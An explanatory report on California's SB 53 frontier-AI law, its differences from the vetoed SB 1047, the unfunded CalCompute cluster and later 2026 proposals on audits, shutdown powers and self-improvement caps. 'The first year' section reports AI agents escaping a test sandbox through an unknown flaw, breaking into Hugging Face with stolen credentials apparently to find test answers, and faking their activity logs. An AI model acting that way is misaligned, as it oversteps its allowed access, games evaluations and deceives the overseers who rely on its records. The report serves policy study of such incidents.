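The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training by the developer count toward the total. A startup that fine-tunes another company's model seems to fall outside the definition, which depends on the computing power the developer itself has used. The definition sets no minimum training cost.

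Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. SB 1047's test was based on spending rather than revenue. A laboratory that has not yet sold anything could therefore spend a billion dollars on training and have only the lighter duties under SB 53, although SB 1047 would have covered it.

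The revenue test could also affect universities. Stanford and the University of California each take in billions of dollars a year, and SB 53 lacks the $100 million spending floor that would probably have kept them out of SB 1047. SB 53 does not define "person". If a court decided that the word includes universities, a university with that much revenue would count as a large frontier developer once it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Fei-Fei Li's fear that a safety law might apply to academia is therefore more realistic under SB 53 than under SB 1047, which she opposed, although SB 53's duties are much lighter.

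### What developers must do

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

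The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from its own internal use of a model. The law does not set a standard for any of them. The developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes an important change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

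The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. But a cautious, vague framework gives the state less to enforce than one with firm promises, and the law lets a company weaken a promise as long as it explains why.

Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to include only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. About every three months, large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

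#### Incidents

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
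- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

The fourth kind is the only one that does not require anyone to have been harmed. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the requirement to report such deception a world first.

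#### Whistleblowers and fines

Frontier developers may not punish a covered employee for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who complained. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway.

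SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a danger are protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which applies to reports of illegal conduct. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes SB 53's narrow coverage to late amendments. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers.

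The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, even if no one was harmed. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

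Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
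| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop a model and the copies it controls | No requirement |
| Release ban | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; fines of up to 10% of compute cost, or 30% for repeat violations, after harm or an imminent threat | No new liability for harm; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
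| Regulator | GovOps and a nine-member board | No new regulator; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general sues |
| CalCompute | Planning report due 1 January 2026, if funded | Planning report due 1 January 2027, if funded |

The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps against misuse of their models by others. Under SB 53, a developer must explain how it deals with that danger.

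Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) says the law provides "disclosure of intentions" and attributes its limits to what California's politics would accept. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough."

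### The plan for CalCompute

The last row of the table changed least. Section 11546.8 of the Government Code, which SB 53 added, creates nearly the same consortium as SB 1047 would have. It sits within GovOps and has 14 members:

| Members | Background | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | University of California, other research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of GovOps |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of GovOps |
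| 3 | Labor organizations | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Public-interest groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates | Senate Rules Committee |

Members are reimbursed for expenses but receive no pay. Like the earlier bill, SB 53 prefers the University of California as the cluster's home and lets the university accept private donations for it. The cluster must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and help its users.

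The consortium's report to the legislature was due by 1 January 2027. It had to include:

- a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing that California already has;
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money;
- a plan for governing and running it;
- rules for its use, including how to choose users and projects;
- an analysis of the state's technology workforce, and ways to rely on existing public employees;
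- details of any proposed deals with technology companies or other private bodies.

The consortium would dissolve once the legislature had the report, so a different body would have to build the cluster if the legislature decided to pay for one.

As under SB 1047, none of this has legal effect without an appropriation. GovOps estimated that planning alone would cost $2.5 million, for expert contractors, infrastructure planning, staff and research (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025). Members' expenses would add at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. The legislature had good reasons to plan before buying a large machine, but the plan's cost was not trivial compared with the resources of the researchers it was meant to help. At Heim and Koessler's price, $2.5 million would have rented about 160 H100 chips for a year, more than twice as many GPUs as Stanford's Natural Language Processing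 Group had.

The safety duties also cost the state money. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, estimated that the Office of Emergency Services' costs might be in the low millions of dollars a year. The legislature did not make those duties conditional on an appropriation. Companies can publish frameworks even if the state has no money to read them, but a consortium can do little without a budget.

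### Who changed sides

Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It supported SB 53 outright. Its letter, which the California Legislature reprints, praises the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic wrote that it and other leading developers already did most of what the bill required, and that without a law, competition might push them to do less. A company that already publishes its safety plans has an interest in making its rivals do the same. Anthropic would have preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. The letter lists five things the bill would require of large companies and does not mention CalCompute.

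Li's position also shifted. After Newsom signed the bill, she, Cuéllar and Chayes said in a joint statement that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Neither the statement nor the report covers public computing.

OpenAI's position is less clear. In an open letter in August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed up to similar federal or European ones. SB 53 grants a small part of this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's. The United States Studies Centre describes OpenAI and Meta as softly supportive of the law but worried about a patchwork of state rules. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California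 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that OpenAI had opposed it.

Three trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) thanked Wiener for the September amendments but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct violations before facing a fine, and an assurance that developers would not be held responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They also thought existing whistleblower law was enough.

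The associations first objected that the bill exempted small developers. They cited the expert group's warning against thresholds based on a company's size, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. But the compute threshold would have excluded DeepSeek whatever it earned, because the main training run of its V3 model took roughly a fourteenth of the chip-hours that 10^26 operations would need. The associations' point about the expert group was stronger, because the legislature had presented the bill as a way to carry out the group's recommendations but ignored its advice on company size.

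### Did CalCompute or the lighter duties make the difference?

CalCompute was in both bills on almost the same terms, and neither bill funded it, so it can hardly explain why one failed and the other became law. The amendments to SB 53 are better evidence of the reason. When the bill contained only the cluster and whistleblower protections, it met no recorded opposition in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Opponents appeared in July over the added disclosure duties, and Wiener responded by cutting those duties back. He didn't change the plan for the cluster, and nobody seems to have asked him to.

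Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 also suggests that he cared most about how heavy the duties were. His main stated objection to SB 1047 in 2024 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempts most companies from the main duties, so it does no more to cover dangerous small models. The legislature wrote into the law that such models might need "additional legislation". Newsom's objection therefore gave him at least as much reason to veto SB 53.

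The expert report also gave Newsom recommendations that he had commissioned himself, and the evidence of dangerous abilities in AI models had grown. Wiener told KQED that he had "worked very hard with the governor" to produce a bill that Newsom would sign. In 2024, Wiener had complained that Newsom offered no advice while the legislature could still amend SB 1047.

CalCompute probably still helped hold the bill's supporters together. Economic Security California Action remained a sponsor, and labor groups were again among the supporters. The cluster also let Wiener and Newsom present a safety law as help for industry. Wiener's office called it "an industrial policy for AI", and Newsom's announcement listed it under "Innovation". This did not commit Newsom to funding the cluster, since a later budget would decide whether anyone even planned it.

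### The first year

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting their isolated test environment to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, apparently to look for the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part, and some faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

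At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was not close to $1 billion, so deception was the only remaining ground for a report. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking, though KQED writes that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. A lawyer could have argued that the faked logs were reportable if they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

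The July 2025 version of the bill would have made a report much more likely. It covered a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", which might have included Hugging Face's costs, and deception regardless of how much the risk had grown. The September amendments removed both. When Newsom signed the law, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

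Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, since the bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, outside investigators saw only what OpenAI allowed. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research could examine 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. SB 1047's yearly audits would have been compulsory, though the company would have chosen and paid the auditor.

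In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, claiming that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws in place.

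Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. In July 2025 her committee added yearly audits to the bill, starting in 2030, that would have helped to answer this question, but the September amendments removed them.

The fullest study of how to carry out the law is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November 2026. Ziosi wrote it with Scott Singer, the lead writer, and eleven others. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and "a critical first step". New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, including models that break into outside databases, and Ziosi and her co-authors expect such incidents to become more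 frequent and more serious.

They want California to strengthen outside testing of models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could sharply accelerate progress. The state still has to settle basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the reports they receive. Some contributors have since joined organizations with a direct interest in the answers. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen works at the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who advised on the study and had opposed SB 1047, now works at OpenAI.

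From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must give the legislature its first advice on the thresholds by that date. The CalCompute report was also due by then.

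## CalCompute in 2026: a plan in law without money

SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, but the consortium still needed an appropriation before it could start. The report was due on 1 January 2027, and the only regular budget that could have paid for the work before then was the one for the year beginning in July 2026. That budget included no money for CalCompute.

### What the state chose to fund

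Newsom proposed that budget in January 2026, and in late April a subcommittee of each house reviewed the requests from GovOps and the Department of Technology. One request concerned SB 53, but only its safety half. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), the department wanted a permanent manager and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants, mainly to advise the legislature each year on which developers the law should cover. It warned that without them it would miss its first deadline, 1 January 2027, which was also the due date for the CalCompute report. The committee's staff recommended approval.

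GovOps, which would have housed the consortium, had other priorities. The California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026) lists GovOps's requests for $4 million a year for a college teaching grant program, $3.6 million for a new civil rights office, and four posts for an education council. Neither agenda lists a request for CalCompute, although GovOps had estimated in 2025 that planning it would cost $2.5 million.

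Daniel Romo, who directs a volunteer group that has taken over the planning, told StateScoop that the May budget review omitted the cluster. The April agendas suggest that the budget had no money for it by then, and that May was the last good chance to add some. Campaigners were asking for an appropriation that spring, and a legislator may have taken up their request. But the administration does not seem to have proposed a sum that the legislature then refused.

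The state's budget shortfall only partly explains CalCompute's lack of funding. In January the state expected a shortfall of $2.9 billion, and the California Department of Finance was cutting agencies' running costs by up to 7.95% and eliminating 6,002 vacant posts. By the time Newsom revised the budget on 14 May, expected revenue over three years had risen by $16.8 billion, according to the California Budget & Policy Center (2026). In its budget, Solano Community College attributes the growth in tax revenue to investors' enthusiasm for AI.

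Newsom proposed saving much of this windfall. According to the law firm Brownstein's *California Budget Report May Revise* (2026), his plan set aside $9.7 billion, avoided significant new spending, and spent slightly less from the General Fund, the state's main account, than he had proposed in January. Planning CalCompute would have taken about one dollar in every 100,000 of the fund's planned $246.6 billion in spending.

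### The governor's order on workers

A week after revising the budget, Newsom asked GovOps for advice on a very similar subject. *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), from the California Governor's Office, mostly concerns AI's effect on jobs. It tells state agencies to study which workers AI might displace, improve early warnings of layoffs and review training programs. But its preamble argues that companies might not develop AI for the public good if doing so is unprofitable, especially given "the concentration of computing power among a handful of private actors". Natalie Foster had made much the same argument for CalCompute, which the order does not mention.

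GovOps had until 15 October 2026 to consult the University of California, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the private sector, and then recommend ways to encourage AI that serves the public. Newsom suggested three possibilities: partnerships with companies, voluntary or mandatory programs that direct some of AI companies' revenue to beneficial uses, and "securing dedicated access to computing power" for research that meets public-interest criteria.

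The state could provide dedicated access without a public cluster by reserving time on a private company's machines, but SB 53 calls for a "fully owned and hosted" platform. Newsom was willing to use private suppliers for the state's own work. In June he announced a contract that gave agencies Anthropic's Claude assistant at half price, StateScoop reports.

It is unclear whether GovOps met the October deadline, because the order required it to advise the governor but not to publish its advice. Its report on AI safety laws, published on 16 November, proposes a surcharge to pay for CalCompute. This resembles the order's idea of using some of the industry's revenue for public purposes, so the report may be at least partly a response to the order, though most of its recommendations concern safety.

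### A volunteer consortium

Supporters of the CalCompute consortium began organizing before the state had funded it. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *What Is CalCompute?* describes a group of University of California students, alumni and faculty, with Berkeley and Riverside as its founding campuses. Its partners include the Economic Security Project, Encode and Secure AI, which are closely tied to the three sponsors of SB 53. In the spring of 2026, the group was collecting nominations for the consortium's 14 seats. The coalition's *What the Consortium Does* said that nobody could fill those seats until the legislature provided the money.

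After the budget left CalCompute out, the volunteers formed a consortium themselves. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," Romo told StateScoop. The 2026 CalCompute Consortium has researchers from seven California universities, including Stanford and the University of Southern California, and people from other organizations, such as New York's Empire AI.

#### Does it have legal standing?

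GovOps's approval does not turn the group into the consortium that SB 53 describes, because legislative leaders appoint six of the consortium's 14 members and GovOps cannot make those appointments. The approval also cannot replace the missing appropriation.

The law, as published by Counsel Stack, directs GovOps to submit "a report from the consortium" to the legislature. A volunteer group's report would not meet that description, but GovOps could forward it and legislators could use it as they would any outside study. *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, still lists a due date of 1 January 2027 for GovOps. GovOps probably has no legal duty to meet that date without an appropriation.

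The group's account of itself is a little confusing. In an appeal for donations on the funding website Manifund, it calls itself CalCompute and says it is "not a government agency", but also claims to have "both the expertise and the mandate" for the work. The group is private, and the law gave this work to a public body.

How much weight legislators give the findings should depend partly on who produced them. Public officials would have appointed the official consortium, including its labor and consumer advocates, whereas the volunteers were campaigning for CalCompute before they began to study its cost. Their estimates may still be sound, but someone without a stake in the outcome should check them.

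#### What the group is doing

The volunteer consortium is mapping which agencies, universities, cities and communities in California have computing power, which public programs use it, and who still needs it. It is also looking at training programs that could use more computing power. Romo said the January report would explain how institutions could share what they have, and he hopes to keep the map up to date afterward. The volunteers have more freedom to do this than the official consortium, which would dissolve after delivering its report.

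The plan on Manifund is broader and closer to the list in SB 53. The group intended to estimate the cost of building and running a cluster by September, including the point at which owning machines becomes cheaper than renting them. It would then work out who could use the cluster, how to prevent misuse, and how to relate to the University of California. In December it would make recommendations on staff and partnerships.

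It asked donors for about $13,700, of which $3,700 was for language models to help with research and writing and $10,000 for computing. At Heim and Koessler's price, $10,000 would rent one H100 chip for less than eight months. The request was about 0.5% of what GovOps had expected the planning to cost. Volunteers can survey existing machines cheaply, but $13,700 is not enough to hire the engineers and infrastructure planners GovOps had in mind.

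### What the universities built

Some of the machines on the consortium's map belong to CENIC AIR, a network that was growing without CalCompute. CENIC, the nonprofit that connects California's schools and universities to a shared high-speed network, runs CENIC AIR with the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Each college buys its own hardware and keeps it on campus, while CENIC and the center operate all of it together, so a small college does not need its own team of specialists. In March 2026, CENIC AIR had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026).

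The center's director, Frank Würthwein, explains in Government Technology that sharing helps because individual universities are too small to spread the cost of expert staff, and that even UC San Diego has struggled to keep its own cluster affordable. He estimates that a system shared by a million students could provide AI services for no more than $10 a year per student. By comparison, the University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 a month per user for the education version of ChatGPT.

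However, Würthwein's figure depends on reaching a million students, and the two products are not equivalent. Craig Hayward, who advises the community colleges on AI, told CalMatters that university-built tools cost less and protect privacy better but are less intuitive (*Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*, reprinted in the Santa Barbara Independent, 2026).

UC San Diego has gone furthest in offering its own tools. It opened its chatbot, TritonGPT, to all employees in spring 2024 and to students in June 2025, and runs it at the San Diego Supercomputer Center to control how people's data is used (UC San Diego Today, *TritonGPT is Here and Ready to Help*). The wider program runs open-weight models on the university's machines and lets people on campus build their own tools (Campus Technology, 2026, *Supporting Citizen Developers and AI Innovation at UC San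 Diego*). In July 2026, the supercomputer center also helped open a computing center for food and agriculture at Fresno State (Haley, 2026, *Supercomputer Center launches at Fresno State*).

The California Community Colleges want to join CENIC AIR. In *The Future of Learning and Generative Artificial Intelligence Budget Request*, they request $21 million for 2027–28: $9 million for hardware and $12 million a year for power, staff, maintenance and training. The money would give all 116 colleges access to the network. The request also cites AI tutoring tools that cut failure rates in basic mathematics from 35% to 11%, but it does not describe the trial, so it is hard to know how close other colleges would come to that result.

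Meanwhile, universities are still buying commercial AI products. California State University has contracts with OpenAI worth about $56 million that run through 2029. In November 2026 the University of California announced another deal to give students ChatGPT, but its spokesperson said the purchase terms were not final.

#### A substitute for CalCompute, or a start on it?

For a student who wants a chatbot or a professor who needs a few chips, CENIC AIR could do much of what CalCompute promised. It would help less with large experiments, because training a big model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, which works best when they are in one building. CENIC AIR has about 50 GPUs per campus on average, and the community colleges plan to buy hardware designed for running models rather than training them.

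The network also serves colleges and universities, whereas CalCompute was meant to serve startups and community groups too. Someone without a campus affiliation has no obvious way to get access. Privately funded researchers face a similar problem. Stella Biderman's organization, EleutherAI, built its own models to study how to stop them from giving instructions for biological weapons, because companies do not let outsiders examine the inner workings of their best models. Marketplace (2025) reports that EleutherAI relies on grants and donated cloud services.

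CENIC AIR could still become the base of CalCompute. The San Diego center is part of the University of California, which SB 53 names as the preferred home, and already has the staff to run such a system. The state would have to pay for a large central machine and persuade campuses to accept outside users. Campuses would probably want their own students and faculty to keep priority, since they bought the chips for them. Lawyers would also have to decide whether machines owned by many separate colleges count as a "fully owned" platform.

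The community colleges have one financial advantage, which is that they are asking for money under Proposition 98, the guarantee of a minimum share of state funding for schools and community colleges. A cluster for universities and startups could not draw on that guarantee and would have to compete with health care and other programs. But the colleges' request is only about a tenth of the $195 million they want for AI and technology.

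### Whether California should pay

New York funded Empire AI much earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024. The state was to provide up to $275 million of the original $400 million, with universities and private donors providing the rest. The first machine was running within the year, and the second cost 16 times the estimated cost of planning CalCompute. California's legislature chose to start with a plan for CalCompute but did not fund the planning.

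The strongest argument against funding CalCompute is that the state's new revenue may not last. Much of it depends on investors' enthusiasm for AI, and Solano Community College notes continuing worries about structural deficits, in which regular spending exceeds regular income. California is also losing billions of dollars in federal funding. A windfall is a reasonable way to pay for machines, but running them is a yearly expense, and in the community colleges' request a single year of operation costs more than the hardware.

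The state could also get more for its money by waiting. At the rate chips have been improving, a one-year delay would provide about 40% more computing power for the same price. But the same reasoning would justify waiting again every year, and researchers go without in the meantime. It also does not justify delaying a planning study, which does not become cheaper as chips improve.

Californians can use federal resources instead. The NAIRR pilot accepts applications from researchers across the country, and the National Research Platform, led by Würthwein, pools 1,465 GPUs from 82 institutions, according to Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses*. CENIC's count probably includes some of the same GPUs. Federal capacity can also disappear, as it did when the NAIRR pilot lost Summit.

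In its opinion articles, the UC CalCompute Coalition also gives political reasons for independence, citing the federal government's break with Anthropic in 2026 and the military's use of commercial AI. These are reasons for a state to avoid depending on one supplier, but they do not show that it needs to own a research cluster. The coalition's argument for helping small institutions with sensitive data is more practical. Clinics and schools must follow strict privacy laws, and it says a public system could give them stable terms without an expensive contract.

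The consortium's report is due shortly before California's new governor, Xavier Becerra, has to propose his first budget in January 2027.

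## The November 2026 proposals: mandatory limits and a surcharge to pay for CalCompute

In his last autumn in office, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom ordered a study of powers that in some respects went beyond those in the bill. GovOps then proposed making AI companies pay for CalCompute.

### Why Newsom changed course

The July attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) mentions cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. The California governor's office counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

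In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 could only predict such things. Ziosi and her co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench bad rules if it acts early or leave people exposed if it waits. SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma, but under the state's interpretation, even the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported.

The politics had also changed. When Newsom ordered the study, he noted that some company leaders were asking for slower development and stricter rules. He is also widely expected to run for president, an ambition that may have inclined him against SB 1047 in 2024 but toward regulation by 2026.

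### Two laws about auditors, and an order

In early September Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state certifies as competent to assess AI models for safety. GovOps must certify them by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). An earlier version would have had a new commission certify them and write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California State Assembly's analysis of that version called the verification organizations "effectively super-auditors", because they would judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum.

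Developers do not have to hire a verification organization. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court may treat an audit under the law as relevant to liability but not as conclusive (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A developer would therefore hire one partly for some protection in court.

AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires anyone who audits AI systems to join a state registry and meet standards of independence and transparency from 2029. It left California with rules for auditors but no requirement that any developer hire one. SB 1047 would have required audits before the rules for auditors were ready.

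Newsom tried to close that gap on 18 September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. He told GovOps to publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and, by 1 December 2027, to do what appears to be the groundwork for the auditor registry. He also gave the agency until 16 November to advise him on four possible changes to the law:

- making large frontier developers host verification organizations inside their labs for regular audits and tests;
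- having those organizations check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verification organization checking that it still works;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover losses of control like the recent ones.

Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The order's preamble recounts the state's record on AI, including the 2024 expert group and SB 53, but doesn't mention SB 1047. None of the four questions concerned computing power for researchers.

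### What GovOps recommended

Four outside experts advised the agency. Alondra Nelson ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Jason Goldman was the first White House chief digital officer. Rob Reich of Stanford had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins had argued since at least 2019 that governments should license private companies to regulate AI, and SB 813 is a modest version of that idea. She made the argument in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

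Newsom announced the four on 23 September, so they had less than eight weeks, whereas Li's group had taken almost nine months. GovOps published their 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, and Newsom promoted it in Washington two days later.

#### Standards and testing

Under SB 1047, a developer would have written its own safety protocol, and a court would have judged whether it had taken reasonable care. GovOps wants the state to write minimum standards, drawing on national and international ones. This would be stricter, but it would also address Andrew Ng's worry about juries, because developers could read the standards in advance. The state would have to keep the standards up to date, because tests in this field soon become too easy.

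GovOps also wants independent testing of the models themselves during training, development and deployment. SB 1047's auditors would instead mainly have checked whether a company was following the bill, and the attorney general could have asked for their unredacted report, according to the California Legislature.

Keeping evaluators independent is a harder problem. GovOps would license verification organizations and revoke the licenses of any that lost their independence or lacked the technical skill. It also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose their own, but it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs, because they wanted the labs to keep working with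 them. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) notes that lawmakers are still learning about the job's pitfalls.

#### Emergency shutdown

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only a court could have ordered a company to stop. GovOps would go further by making large developers demonstrate that they can shut a model down and letting state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

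A shutdown order would work mainly for closed models, which run on machines the developer owns or rents, and only if officials learn of the danger in time. GovOps therefore wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to report more kinds of incidents. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours.

#### AI that builds its successors

The last new power would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 had no equivalent. The fear is that each generation would build the next one faster than people could check it. GovOps would also make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The thresholds in SB 1047 and SB 53 count only the operations used to train a model, so they miss the compute that AI agents use to write code and design experiments for the next one.

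A cap could take several forms. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mention one option, a limit on the percentage of a company's compute that goes to research and development. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and the limit is 20%. It could complete 10^26 operations in about 16 days with all of its chips, but would need about 81 days with 20,000. The company could then speed up again by buying more chips, because the limit is a percentage. A fixed limit would not rise as the company bought chips, but it would need regular updating, like any compute threshold.

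#### Compute, capability or company size

The table compares the proposals with SB 1047 as the legislature passed it.

| | SB 1047 | GovOps report | What triggers the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer's own protocol, with reasonable care | Minimum standards set by the state | The kind of company |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | Testing by licensed organizations, which the state might assign | The kind of company |
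| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop its model | The same, plus emergency orders from the state | A dangerous system and a company that will not act |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 48 hours | An incident |
| AI that builds its successors | Nothing | Power to cap it | How the company uses AI, measured partly in compute |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Adds contractors and former employees to SB 53's protections | Working or having worked for a developer |

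SB 1047 covered models based on the compute and money that went into each one. Most of the new rules depend on the company or on what its systems do. The governor's office says the baseline standards would cover all AI companies, but in his September order the governor asked about audits only for large frontier developers. SB 53 defines that group by training compute and revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI, says the report would let a company qualify through heavy spending on research and development, whatever its revenue. That would bring in well-funded laboratories with no products to sell, which SB 53 leaves out of the group. Companies would presumably still have to meet the training threshold of 10^26 operations.

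Newsom can fairly say that the emergency and self-improvement powers answer his 2024 objection, since they depend on actual danger rather than a model's cost. The baseline standards answer it less well. He also objected in 2024 to strict rules that applied regardless of where a system was used, and minimum standards for every AI company could do the same.

### A new job for CalCompute

GovOps also recommended establishing CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource. StateScoop reports that the cluster could give independent researchers the computing power to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. This would restore the focus on safety research that it lost when Wiener amended SB 1047.

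#### The METR example

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why testers might want public computers. METR depended on OpenAI, the company it was investigating, for records, its budget and one of its main tools. According to Stan, the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for use of a company's models over the internet. OpenAI gave METR the credits, and the model METR used came from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack.

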